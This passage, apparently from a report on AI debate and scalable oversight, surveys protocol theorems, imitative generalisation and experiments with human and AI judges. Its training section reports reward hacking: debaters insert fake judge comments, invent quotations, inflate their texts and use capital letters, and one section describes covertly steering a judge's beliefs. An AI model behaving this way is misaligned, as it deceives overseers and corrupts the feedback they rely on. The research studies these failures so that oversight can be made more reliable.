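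Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol, including those not yet tried, can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. For the 100-step argument, a checker that is right at least 95% of the time needs at least 90 human judgements, counting both the judge's and those Bob looks up. A better protocol would need to use information about how human judgements are related, or perhaps exploit Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

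### What else a correct debate can convey

Even a debate with accurate claims and a correct verdict can influence the judge in ways that nobody checks. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) describe a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe and also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can argue that the bridge is unsafe by choosing evidence that also hints at neglect.

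Holland and colleagues prove that this can happen in the 2023 debate protocol for questions on which people disagree. The protocol has to tolerate small errors in the probabilities Alice reports, so she has some freedom in choosing them. Each choice reveals very little, but over a long debate her choices can convey a lot about a question the debate was not supposed to address, while hardly changing her chance of winning. The result is mathematical and doesn't come from experiments with language models. It also doesn't cover prover-estimator debate, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues list information hidden in the prover's claims as an unsolved problem for their protocol.

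As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when Alice's reports err in the same direction over many rounds, even if each is close enough to pass. In their analysis, an unbiased Alice with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one with a bias large enough for this check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. Longer stretches of debate reveal smaller biases but give the judge more to check. The remedy works only against the persistent bias they studied, and it doesn't stop Alice from leaving out evidence.

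An engineer could therefore confirm every reason to close her bridge and still end up blaming the maintenance crew, though no claim about the crew came up for questioning. If she notices this, she can ask the predictor how likely it is that neglect caused the damage, and question that answer separately.

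## Checking hypotheses that a predictor learned from data

Debate works on arguments that someone can break into steps. But many predictions rest on patterns that a system learned from its data, not on a chain of deductions. In her interview with Filan, Barnes gave an example from physics. One debater says that conservation of energy is the best way to approach a problem, and the other prefers to add up the forces. Each debater's only support is that their own method worked better on past problems.

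They could debate that experience by repeated halving, as in the game about counting primes, until the judge has only one past problem to check. But each time a claim of this kind comes up, an honest debater has to go through all the past problems to get her claims right. Barnes considers this impractical.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the goal that human feedback on an AI's output should be as good as if the person understood all the reasons for it and could reflect on them without limit. A judge who can question a predictor's deductions but not the hypotheses it learned from data may miss most of the reasons and fall well short of this goal.

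### Searching for a hypothesis that people can read

In 2020 Christiano proposed "learning the prior", a way to turn learned patterns into something people can inspect. Barnes (2021) explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*.

A prior is what a learner expects before it sees the data. *Notes on Learning the Prior* describes a neural network's prior as the features of its architecture and training that make it more likely to learn some functions than others. When several patterns fit the training data equally well, this prior determines which one the network applies to new cases, and that pattern may be one that any person would find absurd. Christiano proposes using the human prior instead.

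The system searches for a text z, such as a set of instructions or a list of facts about the world, that gets the highest score on

score(z) = log P_H(z) + Σ log P_H(y | x, z)

- P_H(z) is how probable people find z before they see the data.
- The sum runs over the training data D, which consists of cases x with known answers y.
- P_H(y | x, z) is the probability a person would give to the answer y in case x if she assumed that z was true.

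The first term measures plausibility and the second measures fit. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so this is Bayes' rule using human judgements. The text can also express uncertainty, for example by giving a range for the speed of corrosion.

People can't judge every candidate on every case, so one model learns to predict how plausible they would find a text, and another learns to predict the answers they would give if they assumed it was true. The developers can ask people which of two texts is more plausible instead of asking for exact probabilities. Once the search has found the best text, z*, people use it to answer a sample of the new cases, and a further model learns to imitate their answers. That model trains on the same kind of case it will later face, and people can check any of its answers. People judge how to generalise from the old cases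 to the new ones, a step where a network's prior could do harm.

### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates this with photographs of dogs. The people who label them know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. Every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass.

Suppose there are 100 training photographs, and huskies are the only breed shown on snow. One candidate for z is "snow means husky", and another is "coat and ears mean husky", with a description of the coat and ears. Someone who follows either rule gives the correct label a probability of 95% on every photograph. People find the first rule implausible, because a dog's breed shouldn't depend on the ground, so they give it a prior of 0.01. They give the second a prior of 0.2.

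| | Snow means husky | Coat and ears mean husky |
|---|---|---|
| Log of the human prior | −4.6 | −1.6 |
| Fit (100 × log 0.95) | −5.1 | −5.1 |
| Score | −9.7 | −6.7 |

The gap of 3.0 is the natural logarithm of 20, so the odds are twenty to one in favour of the second rule. These odds come entirely from the prior, since both rules fit the photographs equally well.

The new photographs distinguish the snow rule from the rule about coat and ears. Both rules give the right label for a husky on snow or a greyhound on grass, so a network that had learned the snow rule would have labelled every earlier photograph correctly. For a husky on grass, the snow rule gives "husky" a probability of only 5%, while the rule about coat and ears gives it 95%. For a greyhound on snow, these probabilities are reversed.

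However, a single mislabelled photograph can almost cancel odds of twenty to one. Suppose someone labelled a greyhound on snow as a husky. The snow rule gives that label a probability of 95% and the other rule gives it 5%, so the odds against the snow rule fall from 20 to 1 to roughly even. A second such mistake makes the snow rule 18 times as probable as its rival. Barnes raised a more serious version of this problem with Filan. If the training data contain mistakes, a system that works out how people produced the labels will predict those labels better than an honest model of the world, because it also predicts the mistakes.

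The Scientist AI's world model would instead use its prior in favour of short theories, which on its own might favour the snow rule because that rule is shorter. But the Scientist AI would presumably know a lot about animals from other data, and a theory that already covers dogs needs few extra words to describe a husky. If it still chose the snow rule, a deep dive could expose the mistake. A user who asked why a picture shows a husky and was told that the ground is white could object without knowing anything about breeds.

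She would find it harder to judge a pattern the predictor had learned about bridges, such as that those inspected in March are more likely to close. This sounds as silly as the snow rule, but it could be a good guide if the authorities send inspectors in March to the bridges that worry them most. The pattern would then fail as soon as the authorities changed their schedule. People's sense of what is plausible is less useful in the fields where a predictor is most useful, because they understand those fields less well.

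### A hypothesis too long to read

A realistic z would have to contain everything useful that a network could learn from the same data, and Barnes expects that even an image classifier's knowledge would fill an extremely long text. If z had a billion words, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 33 years to read it. Such a z would also be hard to find, because developers improve a network by calculating which small changes to its weights would help, and there is no such calculation for changes to a text.

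Some knowledge may be impossible to put into words. People can learn to recognize a dog breed from a few pictures, so developers could add pictures to z. It is much less clear what they could add to help someone follow instructions about protein folding.

Barnes hopes that debate can deal with the length of z. When people have to judge how plausible z is, a debater can point to a passage that should count against it and explain why. When they have to apply z to a new case, the debaters can cite the few passages that matter. In the physics example, they would look up the part of z on when to use energy and when to use forces. The system has to go through the data only once, to find z, and every later debate can rely on it. An argument could then end either in a step that the judge can check or in a statement from z.

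But judging z one passage at a time is a poor way to judge it as a whole. As with the 100-step argument, every claim in z can look almost certain even though z is wrong somewhere, and a debater who suspects an error may not know where it is.

### What a bad hypothesis could hide

The search rewards any text that helps people predict the training data, even if it explains nothing. In the interview with Filan, Barnes gives the example of a text z that tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. This z fits the data very well, but people still don't know whether the network will give sensible answers in new cases.

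Only the human prior can rule out the instruction "copy the network". Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and people assign the correct answer a probability of 99% if they copy the network and 95% if they follow readable instructions. Copying then fits the data better by 10,000 × log(0.99/0.95), or about 412. To outweigh that, people would have to consider the readable instructions about 10^179 times as plausible as "copy the network". Nobody can judge plausibility that finely, so developers would probably have to ban instructions to copy the network outright. Barnes hopes instead that whenever a network contains structure that people could understand, a z that spells out the structure will score higher than one that just tells people to trust the network. She called this "sort of doable" but very confusing.

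The network could also be part of z, with notes on what its components do, such as "neuron 327 detects dog ears". Barnes compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. With text alone, the person would have to follow instructions for calculating edges from individual pixels, but with an annotated network, they could learn that the picture contains floppy ears and a tail.

A false note can hide a bad pattern when its error doesn't affect how people label the training data. If a note calls the snow detector a "husky detector", people who rely on it will still label every training photograph correctly. They can notice the problem only from the structure, for example because nothing about ears, tail or coat feeds into the supposed husky detector. If a note instead says "pointed ears" for a component that detects boats, people who use it to label dogs will make mistakes, which would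 expose the error.

Barnes describes imitative generalisation as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and she told Filan that she and her colleagues had no version in mind that seemed likely to work. The main obstacle was finding a form for z that people can still understand and that a computer can search about as easily as it trains a network.

### Comparing models without reading them

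A judge may be able to find out which of two models predicts better without understanding either. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) studies a learner helped by two competing provers, only one of whom is honest. She has to choose the better of two black-box models, and she can look up true answers but needs to look up as few as possible.

They prove that she needs to look up only one true answer. For any ε > 0, the model she chooses has an error at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, and she exchanges only (1 + 1/ε²) × poly(d) bits with the provers, where d is the dimension of the data and poly(d) is some fixed power of it. If ε is 0.1, her model's error is at most 10% higher than the better model's, and the first factor is 101. With a single prover, she would have to look up the true answer for almost every possible input to do comparably well.

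With such a protocol, a learner could pick which of two husky classifiers does better on a set of photographs that includes grass, even if nobody could understand how either one works. The provers' competition replaces the human prior, but only where the learner can look up true answers, which don't yet exist for the rate of colds in 2040. The protocol also shows only which model is better, and both could be bad.

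### When the debaters learn from the judge

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from facts it has learned. For example, they say AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve problems that are intractable in general, probably because it has learned something about which proteins occur in nature. They conclude that research on scalable oversight should focus on learning.

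Their theorems, however, are about what debaters can learn from a judge, while a deep dive has to show the judge what a predictor has learned. In each round of their model, two debaters, a Proposer and a Responder, receive a question x. The Proposer predicts yes or no, the two take turns making n arguments each, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judging rules but not which one the judge uses. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer's prediction differs from the correct answer, which the debaters never see.

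A judging rule v is valid if, for each question, there is exactly one answer y that the Proposer can secure whatever the Responder argues:

∃p₁ ∀r₁ … ∃pₙ ∀rₙ: v(x, p₁, r₁, …, pₙ, rₙ) = y

This y is the correct answer by definition. The model therefore assumes that every correct answer has a defence that convinces the judge. It excludes true patterns that nobody could justify to the judge, so the theorems don't show which learned knowledge a predictor could convey.

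Debaters may make mistakes before they learn the judge's standard. For a given set of judging rules, the *debate learning dimension* is the smallest number of these mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee not to exceed, if they don't choose at random. If the dimension is infinite, they can't guarantee any limit.

#### Opponents and partners

Cooperation matters because rewarding debaters for winning can fail when they don't know the judging rule. A Responder facing a perfect Proposer loses every round whatever it does, so every strategy has the same worst case, even always agreeing with the Proposer. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question, two possible answers and two possible arguments, only one of which is sound. When the Proposer uses the unsound argument, the Responder's reply determines the verdict. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong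 answer and the unsound argument. If the Responder agrees, the judge accepts the answer, and the Proposer repeats it forever. If the Responder always objects, the Proposer makes at most 1.5 mistakes on average.

Lechner and colleagues therefore suggest measuring regret, which counts only the losses that a debater could have avoided. In their example, debaters who minimise their worst-case regret are still wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. This is weaker evidence against having debaters oppose each other than it seems, because the Proposer in the example guesses at random every time the same question comes up, although the first verdict reveals the answer. Guessing doesn't raise its worst-case regret, because other questions already make that regret as high as possible. A Proposer that remembered the verdict would have the same worst-case regret and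 make at most one mistake, even against an opponent.

#### The cost of a wrong verdict

The results on misjudged rounds seem more important for a predictor. Suppose the debaters face the same question repeatedly. The answer is "yes" if one of 40 arguments convinces the judge, and "no" if none does. Cooperating debaters can try two arguments per round, so they know the answer after 20 rounds. If they alternate between "yes" and "no" until then, they make ten mistakes.

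If the judge may wrongly reject the good argument up to five times, the debaters have to try each argument six times before ruling it out, which takes 120 rounds and leads to 60 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid this growth in such cases. With a debate learning dimension of d and k misjudged rounds, mistakes grow in proportion to k × d, and a strategy that uses random choices can keep the average below 16 × k × d. A learner that sees the answers directly does much better, since k wrong answers lead to about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly.

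In another example, the correct answer is the same for every question, and a reliable judge supports it in three quarters of the rounds when the debaters choose their arguments at random. The debaters can follow the majority of past verdicts and make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however long they play. If the judge instead rules for the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, regardless of the arguments, the verdicts support the correct answer only 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 of the time. The verdicts then contain no information about which answer is correct, so the debaters can do no better than guess.

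## Experiments with human and AI judges

Debate can support a prediction only if judges usually reach the right verdict. If a judge errs often enough, as in the last example from Lechner and colleagues, the verdicts contain no information. Since 2022 researchers have measured judges' accuracy, mostly by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge can ask it questions. If judges do just as well with a single consultant, there is little reason to add an opponent.

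### Debates about a text the judge can't see

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long texts. In 2022 Parrish and co-authors had people argue for rival answers in one or two turns. This did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues held longer debates about a text that only the debaters could read. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but debates between GPT-4 models did not help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

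A year later, AI debaters were good enough to help a judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, optimised language models for persuasiveness and again hid the text from the judge. Weaker AI judges chose the right answer 76% of the time, against 54% in tests without a debate, as Quanta Magazine reported. The same year, a Google DeepMind team that also included Kenton tested debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but not consistently better than when they answered alone, according to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

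Debaters have since become far more capable, and researchers have started to train them on judges' verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), but still with a text that only the debaters could read. In three studies from 2026, the debaters have no such text, so they can help the judge only through what they know or how well they reason.

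### People judging claims about science

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten topics that few people know well, such as nuclear fusion, exoplanets and supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the first statement is that the United States held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it paid for exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, each defending one statement in at most 100 words per turn. In the debate about supersonic flights, one copy cited Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

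The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and the rules forbade them to look anything up. Each chose a statement, read a debate and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they instead questioned one copy of Claude, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The study covers 507 people in five conditions. For the two most important conditions, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

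| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 | 41 |
| Right after | 53 | 39 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate raised accuracy from 41% to 58% (p = 0.028), while consultancy left it about the same. Both methods corrected a similar share of the people who started out wrong, 35% with debate and 41% with consultancy. Debate did better because only 11% of those who started out right switched to the wrong answer, compared with 44% after consultancy. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more, even though their overall accuracy had barely changed.

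The debate group happened to start with fewer right answers, and its final accuracy is not reliably higher than the 49% after consultancy (a simple comparison gives p ≈ 0.24). However, the low start doesn't explain the gain, because people who just guessed again would have lost about half of their right answers, and the debate group lost a tenth.

The opponent's contribution to this is harder to determine. One debater always defended the truth, while in some consultancies nobody did. Participants in the debate group also read text from two AI speakers instead of one. The study did not include a group with two consultants on the same side, which would have shown how much the extra text matters.

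Participants' earlier beliefs still mattered a great deal after debate. Before seeing the specific statements, they had chosen between two general claims, such as whether anyone has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. With debate, those who chose correctly went from 62% to 70% on the specific statements, and those who chose wrongly went from 20% to 44%. The second group improved more but remained below chance.

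Another 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58% of the time, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it is unclear whether debating one claim corrects people's beliefs about related ones. This matters for a deep dive because a user who finds a false premise would also want to drop any beliefs that depended on it.

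Combining several judges helped somewhat. The researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted each group's votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, or from 46% to 65% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy, which was 63% before the discussion and 62% after it.

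Carro and colleagues took the true statements from reliable sources but did not have specialists check the pairs, and some are open to dispute. For example, they class as false the claim that nobody has yet made human organs by 3D printing, but whether it is false depends on what counts as an organ. They also used Claude without training it to win, so their participants never faced a debater that had practised on people.

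### AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The table shows how often the AI and human judges chose the true statement.

| Judge | Before the debate | After | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
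| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |

All five commercial models were still more accurate than people after the debate, though the study's title might suggest that people are better judges. Most of the facts were probably in these models' training data, so the debate gave them little new information. The result for Gemma, a small model, is more worrying. It usually gave the right answer before the debate, but did no better than guessing after reading a persuasive case for each side. None of the three small open models tested improved significantly.

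To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate slightly strengthened Claude Sonnet 4's attachment to whichever belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with the false one. Consultancy had the opposite effect, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% with the true belief and raising it from 11% to 21% with the false one. Other models reacted differently. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20% after a debate. These results are weak evidence of how stubborn the judges were, because the prompt told them both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. A judge that kept its assigned belief may simply have followed the first instruction.

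When a panel of seven Claude Sonnet 4 judges discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 17% of the time but a wrong answer only 9% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where the figures were 11% for correct answers and 28% for wrong ones. The judges in the mixed panels also had different invented biographies, so the mix of models may not fully explain the difference.

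### A critic that is free to agree

In most earlier experiments, some AI systems had to defend answers they would not have chosen. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dropped this requirement. A proposer solves a problem, and a critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, *open consultancy*, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

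The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must work out the rule behind coloured grids. Judges saw the whole problem and the proposed solution, so they lacked only the skill to check it. The researchers knew the correct verdict from hidden tests and answer grids.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct solutions and identifying incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves all of them, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is only 41%. This matters because a one-sided defence makes judges more likely to approve everything.

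In the table, "solves alone" is the share of problems that the debater and the judge can each solve without help. The last column is the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem rather than summarising what it had read.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
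| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 7.3 to 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Elasky and colleagues consider approving wrong solutions the more important mistake in training, because rewarding a model for wrong answers teaches it that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

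The gain apparently came from a single independent check. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and judges reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, adding a second consultant gave judges more text but did not close the gap to debate. Because the critic could agree with the solution, this arrangement is closer to peer review than to the 2018 debate game.

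Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must offer a "usable advantage". This means that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections rather than just decide whether to trust them. Both conditions held for the first three pairs and failed for the last two. The gpt-oss critic was no better than its judge at spotting errors, and the judge mostly stopped checking once the critic's comments appeared.

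The critic corrected different mistakes depending on the judge's initial bias. On their own, Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Qwen judge tended to approve too many solutions, so the critic mainly helped them reject wrong ones. Opus 4.5 rejected too many, and debate more often changed its verdict to accept a correct solution than to reject a wrong one.

The two-part explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same five pairs it explains. In every pair, the two conditions either both held or both failed, so the results can't show whether either is enough by itself. For the larger Qwen pair, a simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points by raising the consultancy score. None of these models had been trained for debate. Elasky and Nakasako had earlier found that choosing the best of four speeches helped debate on visual puzzles in particular, which suggested to them that training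 might change the results.

### Training a model against a judge

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a model to give answers that another AI grades highly. If the grader makes systematic mistakes, such as trusting an authoritative tone, the model learns to exploit them, and its grades keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called reward hacking. Carro and colleagues use the term "judge hacking" when AI systems exploit the biases and prior beliefs of a human or AI judge.

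Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent prevents this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that never changed. In the baseline, the model played Alice, and the judge read her solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times, and each player earned their share of the votes, so six votes for Alice gave her 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

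The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results. In the baseline, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the rewards kept rising. With debate, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues care more about the stability than the two-point gain, since developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

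In the baseline, Alice used crude tricks, inserting fake comments from the judge or from Bob. After 30% of training, she did this about 90% of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debate version, Alice did not start doing this, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

#### When the critic hacks the judge

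Bob learned to manipulate the judge too. In early experiments he wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers then limited him to 50, 100 or 150 words, which solved the problem but left less room to explain a subtle error. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless developers restrict the players.

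A prompt telling Bob to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions did not help. He conceded often at first but rarely by the end, because conceding brought him no reward. The reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, she learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

With a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than fifty words without reasoning first, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and put claims in capital letters. When Alice could reply to him, the judge became more accurate, and Alice's accuracy nearly returned to the level she had reached with the stronger judge. She won those exchanges partly by also using capital letters.

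In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and he learned to do this reasonably well. He improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. A critic may therefore detect that an answer is wrong and still be unable to persuade the judge.

#### Where the gain came from

Extra text alone does not seem to explain the benefit. When Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, the model hacked the judge even faster than in the baseline. Debates with a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than the baseline, so the critic apparently had to improve along with Alice.

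Hacking may also have appeared later partly because Alice was learning more slowly. To keep the debates stable, the researchers set the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch was used to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning would not obviously explain her higher peak, however.

The judge's own ability also mattered. It could solve about 67% of the new problems itself, so it often had some idea of the right answer before it read Bob's criticism. The much weaker version of the judge was far easier to fool.

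The evidence consists of four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. Other laboratories can't repeat the experiment exactly, since the problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. In a similar project by Wells and co-authors, accuracy also improved, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems in that project were too easy for the model, which led the researchers to limit the model's reasoning artificially.

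### Why the results differ

The clearest gains occurred when judges lacked information that a debater could give them. A quotation from a hidden story can settle a question, and so can the name Concorde for someone who has never heard of it. The commercial AI judges in the study by Carro and colleagues had less to gain because they already knew most of the facts. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works better when it supplies information than when it has to change a belief. This fits the results for the AI judges, but the people who improved most had started with the wrong general belief. Their beliefs may have been easy to change because the topics were unfamiliar.

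A judge who sees everything but lacks skill has to follow the criticism and check it, which the gpt-oss judge mostly failed to do. Training may help. The forum post *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports that, after fine-tuning, weak judges benefited from debates on hard multiple-choice questions, even though the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judges. An engineer would probably also need some practice before she could judge debates about corrosion well.

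A large gap in ability between debater and judge is neither necessary nor sufficient for debate to help the judge. Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best with a gap of intermediate size. But in the study by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen debater and the gpt-oss debater each solved about 9% more of the problems than their judges, and debate clearly helped only the Qwen debater's judge. The critic's advantage at spotting errors predicted the result much better than its advantage at solving problems.

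Rebuttals didn't measurably help judges that could check a criticism themselves, either in that study or with the standard judge of Kenton and colleagues. They mattered when the judge was so weak that Bob could bluff. Someone who can look up the calibration log may therefore need only one precise objection to a prediction. Someone who can't evaluate the objection also needs to hear the reply, though both sides may be bluffing.

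How debate compares with consultancy also depends on who chooses the consultant's answer. A judge who always believes the consultant will be right 50% of the time if the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, but 90% of the time if the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 90% of the time. Debate therefore looks far better when the consultant's answers are assigned. A predictor gives its own answer and then explains it, so the open consultancy of Elasky and colleagues is the more relevant comparison, and debate beat it for only three of the five pairs.

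The experiments with people have not included the hardest test, which is debaters trained on human verdicts. Kenton and colleagues showed what an AI learns to do to an AI judge over a long training run. People might not be swayed by long texts or capital letters as easily as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is, but trained debaters could find other weaknesses. They might start with judges' general beliefs, since the study by Carro and colleagues found a difference between right and wrong ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) also studied judges with strong prior beliefs, on COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, debate beat consultancy in that study, though people improved less.

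Having several judges is only a partial defence, because a trained debater would look for the mistakes that most of them share.

### From answer keys to forecasts

All of these experiments had an answer key, and the judge chose between a right answer and a wrong one. The story contained the answer, the program passed or failed its tests, and the mathematics problem had one solution. There is no such key for the 7% forecast about colds.

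Some parts of the explanation for that forecast are much closer to the experimental tasks. Checking whether a trial of ultraviolet light found a significant reduction means answering a question about a text the judge hasn't read, so a critic with a verified quotation could help a lot. A judge can check whether five stated probabilities fit together by doing a small calculation, much like checking the logic of a short program. The results for people suggest that an opponent would help most by keeping a sensible reader from accepting a false reason. But the step from the four reasons to 7% resembles none of the tasks, and a critic may have no advantage over the judge in assessing it.

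Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Developers could test this on forecasts whose outcomes are already known, by seeing whether the critic can tell which probabilities were too high or too low. For long-range forecasts, they would have to assume that the critic's skill on short-range questions carries over, as they do for the predictor.

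The error rates of human judges would need separate measurements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* bases its guarantees on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Experiments that record only the final verdict measure neither rate. For example, a judge can reach the right verdict on the bridge even if she misread the calibration log.

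#### Models that review each other's forecasts

Several experiments on forecasting used a related method, in which AI models exchange reasons without an opponent or a judge. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 questions from a forecasting tournament to groups of three models. Each model made a forecast, read the whole group's forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own forecast. The researchers scored the median forecast by log loss, which is lower when the forecast gave a higher probability to what happened.

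When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all had the same background information, the review reduced the loss from 0.501 to 0.481. That is equivalent to raising a typical probability for the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The p-value was 0.017, but the study ran four such tests without correcting for multiple testing, and a standard correction would raise it to about 0.07. Forecasts from groups of three copies of one model became slightly worse.

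The gain may have come from the differences between the models. It probably did not come from one model giving another a fact it lacked, because extra background information did not significantly improve the forecasts. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) also used three different models and had them discuss 44 events at the 2026 football World Cup in a chat room until they agreed. The agreed forecasts had better Brier scores than an average of the models' separate forecasts. On other tasks, the advantage disappeared when the group consisted of copies of one model. This is a reason not to use a copy of the predictor as its only critic, since the copy would probably miss the same errors.

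*AIA Forecaster* (2025) comes somewhat closer to having a judge. Its system makes several forecasts, and a supervising AI investigates where they disagree. This approach improved substantially on simply averaging the forecasts, but the supervisor does more than rule on arguments, since it also works to resolve the disagreements. The quality of a written explanation seems to be a weaker guide. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) scored the written reasons in forecasting tournaments and found that keeping the forecasts with the best-scoring reasons did not consistently improve the combined forecast.

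Researchers could test debate on forecasts more directly with questions that resolved after the models' training ended. One group of judges would read a predictor's explanation and state a probability. A second group would also read a critic's objections. To separate the effect of criticism from that of extra text, a third group would read the explanation and a second supporting one as long as the objections. The study would need about 270 to 1,100 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the one Schneider and Schramm found, if the gain varied as much from question to question as theirs did.

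## Peer review by humans and by AI

A user who asks a predictor to justify a claim does much the same as a scientist who reviews a colleague's manuscript. In several trials, researchers measured how often scientific reviewers find errors by planting errors in manuscripts and counting how many the reviewers reported.

### Errors planted in medical papers

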